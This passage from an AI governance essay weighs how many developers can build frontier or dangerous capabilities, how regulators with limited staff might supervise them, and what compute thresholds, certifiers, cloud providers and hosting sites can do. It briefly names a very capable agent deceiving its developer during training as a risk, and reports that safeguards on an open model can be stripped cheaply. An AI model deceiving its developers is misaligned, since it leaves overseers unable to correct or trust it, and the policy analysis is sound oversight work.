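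| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (October 2026 estimate) | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Together, the estimates suggest a gap of about four to eight months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed since then. It is unclear whether it was still narrowing in late 2026, because AISI's comparison relied on models from February 2026 and earlier. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came later and showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Epoch's later estimate is towards the top of AISI's range, but it used different tests.

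Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train on the questions or on similar ones. Kimchi describes a May 2026 analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle that found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. All these comparisons are with models that companies have released, so the gap with the models that leading developers use internally must be longer.

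Chinese companies, chiefly Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, make most of the strongest open-weight models. CAISI noted in its evaluation of an earlier version of Moonshot's Kimi that a growing number of Chinese companies had reached China's domestic frontier. American developers publish weights too. OpenAI and Google have released smaller open models, and in July 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, according to Tunguz.

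This supply depends on the companies continuing to give their models away. Alibaba already withholds the weights of some of its best models and sells access instead. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the number of companies with near-frontier weights would grow much more slowly, though nobody could recall the weights already in circulation.

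### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported on a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They said the models are already widely used, but that much of this use is hard to track. They found that companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

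Its three case studies are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The report describes the three companies only as illustrations, and they can't show how common using Chinese models is. It also argues for an American alternative to these models, so its authors had a reason to stress how far they have spread. But usage rankings also suggest that Chinese models are widely used. China Economic Review's *US advisory says China’s open-source AI threatens US lead*, citing Reuters, says they dominate the rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, two services that developers use to find and run models.

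Those rankings leave out the many businesses that buy access directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are weak evidence about the whole market. They do show which models people are most likely to modify.

### Capable developers that the laws miss

Several developers with strong models fall below a legal threshold. Epoch estimates that GLM-4.7, from Zhipu, and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took less than half of the 10^25 training operations at which Europe presumes systemic risk. Smaller projects fall below the threshold too. The largest model in the open *K2-Horizon* (2026) family uses about 24 billion parameters at a time and would have to train on some 70 trillion tokens to reach it. The European Commission could still designate any of these models, but the American states have no such power.

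Anysphere and Thinking Machines are both American. Anysphere is easy to find, but it probably counts only the computation it added to Kimi. Thinking Machines is a young start-up and may earn far less than the $500 million a year that triggers the main duties, however much computation Inkling took.

Moonshot and Zhipu are harder for a regulator to reach even if they do meet the tests. Bot Mutiny notes from the House report that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. A developer that gives its weights away may therefore have no American office, contracts or sales that could be used to put pressure on it. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models also reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

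These models can do harm. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. The House report says that in September 2026 an American developer judged Zhipu's newest model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. As a competitor, the American developer has an interest in making this comparison, but AISI's measurements make it believable. The report adds that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computation.

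### Three numbers that move apart

"How many frontier developers are there?" is really three questions, and their answers have begun to diverge.

The count is smallest when it includes only companies whose models are close to the best in the world. Bennett counted three to six, and Moonshot might be one more. A company has to keep growing to stay in this group because its rivals are growing too, and cheaper computation helps them as much as it helps the company. The number could even fall. If one training run used half of the world's training computation, the formula above implies that about five models would be within a factor of ten of it, perhaps from two or three companies.

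The number of companies above a fixed computing threshold grows with the supply of chips. Epoch finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a share of new chips that can support a training run of 10^25 operations today will support one of 10^26 in two and a half years. Companies far from the frontier will therefore cross the threshold unless legislators raise it.

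The third number, companies able to produce a given dangerous capability, depends on how much computation that capability needs. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations, and better methods cut the requirement to a third every year. The requirement would fall below the American threshold of 10^26 after just over two years and below the European threshold of 10^25 after a little more than four. A company could then build the capability without being covered by either compute test. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, companies could avoid the American threshold after one year.

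Releasing a model's weights can raise the third number overnight. Until 26 July, only one company had Kimi K3. After the release, any company with a few dozen good chips could run and modify it, but the number of companies at the frontier did not change.

The order in which these numbers matter may be more useful to a regulator than their size. For roughly the first four to eight months after a new danger appears, only a handful of companies can produce it, and officials can meet all of them. After that, companies the regulator has never heard of may be able to produce it too.

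## Which advantages survive if thirty or a hundred developers matter?

With thirty developers to oversee, a regulator of ordinary size would first lose its dedicated team for each developer, and soon after much of its ability to tailor supervision to each one. Its ability to compare developers would suffer less and in some ways improve. The regulator could still supervise a few companies closely by giving the rest much less attention, as bank and audit regulators do. That makes sense while most of the danger comes from those few, but less so as dangerous capabilities get cheaper and spread to other developers.

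### Sixty specialists

Consider a regulator with 60 specialists, about half as many again as the EU's AI safety unit. Suppose that:

- ten of them manage the office, write rules and keep the register, and the other 50 each work 44 weeks a year, which gives 2,200 person-weeks;
- the office compares all developers on four subjects a year, and each comparison takes eight person-weeks per developer (a tenth of what the 2009 bank stress test took per bank);
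- setting and checking requirements tailored to one developer takes 20 person-weeks a year;
- there is always one contested enforcement case for every five developers, and each case occupies three people full time;
- any time left over goes to dedicated teams.

| Person-weeks a year under these assumptions | 10 developers | 30 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four comparisons | 320 | 960 | 3,200 |
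| Tailored requirements | 200 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Enforcement cases | 264 | 792 | 2,640 |
| Total | 784 | 2,352 | 7,840 |
| Left for dedicated teams | 1,416 | None (152 short) | None (5,640 short) |

With ten developers, the office has 32 people left for dedicated teams, or about three per company. That is far fewer than the New York Fed's average of 13, but three people can get to know a company.

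With 30 developers, the office runs out of staff time before it can assign anyone to a team. It could write common rules for the more routine matters. If that cut the work on requirements from 20 person-weeks per developer to five, seven people would be free to follow the 30 companies.

With 100 developers, the regulator would need more than three and a half times its current staff. It might make one comparison a year instead of four, apply the common rules to every developer, and spend the rest of its time on enforcement. It could then handle about seven cases at once instead of 20. Developers would soon notice that two out of three breaches went unpunished, and fines would have to be three times as large to deter them equally well.

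Comparison is the exception, because some of its weaknesses come from having few developers to compare. A year without an accident at ten developers is consistent with an annual risk of up to 26 percent per developer. With 30 developers that upper limit falls to about 10 percent, and with 100 to 3 percent. The office could also publish statistics without revealing which company had an incident. But it would have to rely on questionnaires for most companies, and could not check many of the answers.

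To give each developer as much attention as it could with only ten, the regulator would need 160 people for 30 developers and 510 for 100. At the earlier figure of $250,000 per employee, each developer's share of the cost would stay below $1.5 million a year. That would be trivial for the largest companies but might matter to a small laboratory. Recruiting 510 people would be harder than funding them, since that is about five times the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute.

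### Close supervision for a few

The alternative is tiered supervision. Suppose the office gives each of the top six developers 220 person-weeks however many others it supervises, the same amount each developer got when there were ten. That leaves 880 person-weeks, or about 37 for each of the other 24 if there are 30 developers, and about nine for each of the other 94 if there are 100.

European banking supervision works this way. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises 112 banks, according to its *Significance Assessment* (2025), and reviews the list every year. National authorities supervise the other 1,828 day to day, within a framework that the ECB sets and monitors, The Brussels Times reports in *New ECB supervision head appointed amid shifting focus on smaller banks*. The smaller banks hold only about 15 percent of the industry's assets, the ECB says in its annual report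 for 2025. That year it launched 163 on-site inspections of the large banks.

The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. The PCAOB inspected 171 firms in 2024, only 14 of them on the annual cycle, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

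The Board found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits it checked at the six largest American firms, and in 61 percent at independent firms on the three-year inspection cycle. Less frequent inspection may be part of the reason, but small firms also have fewer experts and less money. Foreign members of the big international networks are on the three-year cycle too, and their rate was also 26 percent, so belonging to a large network seems to matter more than frequent inspection. Annual inspection doesn't guarantee sound audits either. BF Borgers was on the annual cycle in 2023, and in May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shut the firm down over a fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings.

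Both systems sort firms by size, which is a reasonable guide to how much damage a failing bank or auditor could do but a much worse one for AI developers. If a small company's model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company's low revenue does not limit the number of deaths. An AI regulator would therefore have to sort developers partly by what their models can do, which means testing the models in the lower tier. Nine person-weeks a year might be enough for that testing and little else.

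### The bank that outgrew its supervisors

A company can also change faster than its supervisors do. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The Federal Reserve supervised larger banks more intensively, but in 2018 it had raised the threshold for this from $50 billion to $100 billion of assets. In its 2023 review of SVB's failure, the Federal Reserve estimated that the change delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. The hours supervisors spent on SVB fell from 2017 to 2019, even as the bank grew.

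The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco started building a new team only after SVB moved to the upper tier in February 2021. In March it asked for 12 more people, for a total of 20, and it got approval in June. By December 2022 the team had 15. Staff described a "cliff effect" between the programmes for the two tiers. They had not prepared the bank earlier partly because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards to a bank still in the lower tier.

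In November 2021, the new team told SVB about six weaknesses in how the bank made sure it had enough cash, and considered lowering its governance rating. But the old team had rated the bank satisfactory in July, and officials thought a downgrade so soon would need more evidence. The downgrade came in August 2022. Supervisors then began drafting an agreement that would commit the bank to fixing its problems, and were still working on it the following March. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's banking regulator closed SVB the next day. The bank still had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve.

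The review put much of the blame on earlier policy, which was convenient for Michael Barr, who led it and had taken charge of supervision in July 2022. But the Federal Reserve's inspector general made the same criticism, finding that supervision had not kept up with SVB's growth and that officials had handled its move between tiers badly (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

The first downgrade came 18 months after SVB changed tiers. In that time, an AI developer could go from well behind the frontier to very near it and release several models. An AI regulator should therefore start building a team before a company reaches the threshold, perhaps when it orders enough chips for a much larger training run. The new team should also make its own assessment of the company, without having to justify every disagreement with the old team. The ECB already looks for small banks that are growing quickly in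 important businesses, and an AI regulator could easily run a similar search among 30 developers if they had to report their computing capacity.

### A threshold that rises with the frontier

Legislators can also keep the number of covered firms small by raising the compute threshold as training runs grow, which Kumar and Manning call a frontier-connected threshold. Their forecast implies that a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover a steady 15 or so new models a year, while a fixed threshold would cover a growing number.

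But a rising threshold lets go of dangerous models sooner. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations, the largest run at the time, so that the law covers anything above 10^26. Better methods then cut the computation it needs to a third each year, while the largest run grows fourfold. After t years, a developer can build the capability without being covered once

10^27 ÷ 3^t < 10^26 × 4^t, or 12^t > 10.

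That happens after 11 months, compared with 25 months if the threshold stays at 10^26. The requirement may fall faster than that. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts efficiency gains at about 400 percent a year, which would cut the requirement to a fifth each year.

| Computation needed each year | Fixed threshold of 10^26 | Rising threshold |
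|---|---|---|
| Falls to a third | 25 months | 11 months |
| Falls to a fifth | 17 months | 9 months |

The rising threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it shortens the period in which the regulator covers a dangerous capability by more than half at the slower rate and by nearly half at the faster one. That may be acceptable if the purpose is to study new capabilities as they appear, but it is poorly suited to controlling models that could help terrorists, because these remain just as dangerous after more advanced models appear.

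The regulator would also have to collect figures on training computation in confidence, because the leading developers keep them secret. But announcing a threshold based on those figures would reveal roughly how much computation the leader had used.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would drop the model-based test. Their sample law covers any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The law then applies to everything the company does, including its small models and internal security.

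They argue that training computation is becoming hard even to define. It is unclear whether a developer should count the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that it had to restart. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all that use might count as training too. Companies could choose whichever definition kept them below the threshold. Two states might also define it differently, so that a company was covered in one and exempt in the other. Officials can track spending more easily, and legislators would not need to change a spending threshold as often.

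A spending test would also cover rich laboratories with no sales. They escape the main duties in the American state laws, but their research spending would quickly pass $1 billion.

A developer might try to split its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious in so small an industry. Their reply is convincing for frontier companies, which are closely watched, but it would be weaker with 100 developers, some of them little known.

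The more serious objection is that a spending test misses dangerous models that cost little to make. A company that downloads Kimi K3 and retrains it on virology might spend a few million dollars, far below any sensible threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate regime for second-tier developers if there are few enough of them, but doubt that the number would stay small for long. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between governments. Ball and Ramakrishnan most firmly endorse investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

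They still want a regime for the largest companies in such a world, because some risks, such as a very capable agent deceiving its developer during training, would remain concentrated there. A spending test suits that risk well. To cover biological misuse, legislators would need to add a test based on what a model can do, like the one the European Commission can use to designate models below its threshold.

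### Private certifiers

A regulator could instead oversee a few organisations that each check many developers. In Ball's proposal, the government would license private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The private bodies would compete on cost and method, and the government would try to stop them from competing on leniency.

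Some states have begun to build something similar. California's Senate Bill 813 sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" from January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Virginia would study the idea, and it also reports that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot.

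A regulator with the 50 specialists from the earlier example could assign eight to each of six certifiers. But if properly examining each of 100 developers takes five people, the certifiers would still need to find 500 experts. Private firms can pay more than a government and may find them sooner, though they would be hiring from the same small pool.

The main weakness of certification is that it is voluntary. The protection from lawsuits it offers is worth most to a rich company with American customers. A Chinese laboratory that gives its weights away and owns nothing in the United States has little to fear from an American court, so it gains almost nothing from a certificate. Ball also concedes that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor use, and cannot guarantee other safeguards because people with the weights can remove them. A certifier could therefore correctly judge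 such a model safe as published while people use altered versions that are unsafe.

A system of private checkers can end up concentrated in a few powerful firms, as financial auditing has. The four largest firms audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the American stock market's value, so the regulator has few firms to watch, but those firms are powerful. The share of their inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 20 percent in the 2024 inspections to 8 percent in the 2025 inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), which puts the odds of a drop that large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000.

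In the meantime, the SEC had replaced all but one of the audit regulator's board members and cut its budget and staff. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some findings, but calls this speculation because the process is secret. The firms may really have improved, as they had the year before. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and an AI regulator that relied on a few certifiers would raise the same doubts.

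### Cloud providers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell about three-fifths of the world's cloud computing, so a regulator might be able to supervise many developers through these few companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers verify who their large customers are, keep records of very large training runs, and cut off customers who break the rules. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to identify foreign customers and report when one trained a large, potentially dangerous model. It did not finish the rule before President Biden left office.

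This could work for new frontier-scale models, because a cloud company will notice a customer who needs 32,000 H100 chips for three months. The regulator could learn about an unknown developer before its model existed, which would help the regulator start a supervisory team in time.

Using cloud providers to find developers would hardly work for companies that modify existing models. Kimi K3 fits on 18 H100s, which can be rented for nearly three days for $3,000, at about $2.50 an hour per chip. Thousands of ordinary customers place orders of that size. To find the dangerous one, the provider would have to inspect what each customer was computing, and hospitals and banks pay for cloud services on the understanding that the provider won't do that. A customer who wanted to avoid inspection could also use a smaller provider or buy the chips.

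The largest cloud providers also have conflicts of interest. Google develops frontier models itself, Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A rule that made them police AI training would give them details of their competitors' plans and a reason to be stricter with those competitors than with other customers.

Cloud controls may be more useful against large-scale misuse. Someone who wants to run thousands of hacking agents on an open-weight model needs many chips for as long as the attack lasts. Providers could watch for the attack itself, much as they already look for spam and stolen credit cards, without needing to know how the customer got the model.

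### Sites that host models

Most people who download an open-weight model get it from a few sites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. Governments could require these sites to hold back very capable models until someone has tested them, and to remove versions that people have altered for hacking or weapons work.

Attempts to remove AI models from the internet have a poor record when people want the files. In late February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model. About a week later, somebody posted them publicly on BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model remained easy to find. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board, after people had downloaded it more than a thousand times.

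K3 is much larger, so it takes longer to share, but that is no problem for a company or a determined group. Alibaba also runs ModelScope, a hosting site in China, and users could move there in response to an American or European rule.

Controls on hosting would still stop some careless or impulsive people. Site operators could also tell a regulator which models people download most and which modified versions are spreading. An office with nine person-weeks for each second-tier developer needs that information to decide which developers to examine. But the number of people who hold the weights can only rise, whatever the sites do, and officials face the same problem as with CFC-11, where the producers that mattered were the ones nobody had registered.

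### After the weights are public

Supervisors have the most influence over an open-weight model before its release. They can ask for tests in which experts retrain it for harmful tasks, since people will try that after release. They can press the developer to sell access for a few months before releasing the weights, while it can still watch for misuse and switch the model off. If they have the power, they can delay or forbid the release.

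After a developer releases a model's weights, regulators can fine the company, demand better tests next time and warn the public, but they can't recall the copies, see what people ask the model, or make users install a safer version. Closing the company wouldn't help either, because people could keep running their copies.

Developers abroad can publish a model before the regulator has seen it. Bank regulators handle foreign firms by insisting on a local presence. From January 2027, banking groups from outside the EU will need a physical presence there to take deposits or make loans, according to the ECB. The EU's AI Act similarly requires foreign developers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative in the EU, even if the models are open. A bank will accept such terms because it can't do business in Europe otherwise, but a laboratory that earns nothing from its European users loses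 little by ignoring them.

The regulator can still act against local companies that use or host the model, but this will not stop attackers, who will use it without permission. Only the developer's government can reliably stop a release. For Chinese models, American and European supervision therefore depends on diplomacy or on China's reasons for caution.

### How much time does a warning buy?

The best reply to all this is Ball's argument that a government that watches the leading developers can learn which abilities will soon be available to many more people, including malicious ones. Society is least prepared for an ability when it is new, so a government should study it while only a few companies have it.

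The length of the warning is roughly

months officials know before release + months until open-weight models catch up − months officials take to understand the danger and tell people who can act.

Open-weight models have recently taken about four to eight months to catch up with the leading models. If supervisors see an ability two months before release and need one month to warn defenders, defenders get five to nine months to prepare. Without supervision, the ability would be discovered at release, and the same one-month delay would leave three to seven. Supervision adds only two months in this example because anybody can test a released model. It adds much more when a developer keeps a model to itself, since supervisors may then be the only outsiders who know about the ability. Supervision also lets them check the developer's own account of the danger.

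In one real case, defenders against hacking had about five months between when Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos Preview and when another developer judged that Zhipu had a comparable model for building exploits.

Defenders can fix many flaws in five months, but they will not fix them all. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* measured how quickly organisations applied available fixes for software flaws that attackers were known to be using. Half of the flaws were still open after about 55 days, a fifth after six months and 8 percent after a year. Defenders who first have to find the flaws will need longer. They can use frontier models to search for them, though, which is one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan want those models in wide use.

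Biological defences take longer still. In 2020, the United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. Governments would need more than a few months to stockpile protective masks or pass a law requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders. So for biology, an early warning is mostly a reason to speed up work that should already be under way.

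The preview also fails if an ability first appears in a model the supervisors are not monitoring. Training Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA from the nonprofit Arc Institute, took about a fifth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Such a specialised model could acquire a dangerous biological ability before any general-purpose frontier model did.

A warning is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it, such as those who run hospitals, power grids and widely used software. An AI regulator does not normally deal with them, so it would have to build those relationships in advance. Assigning six of the 60 specialists to this full time would take 264 person-weeks a year, as much as the office spends on enforcement against ten developers.
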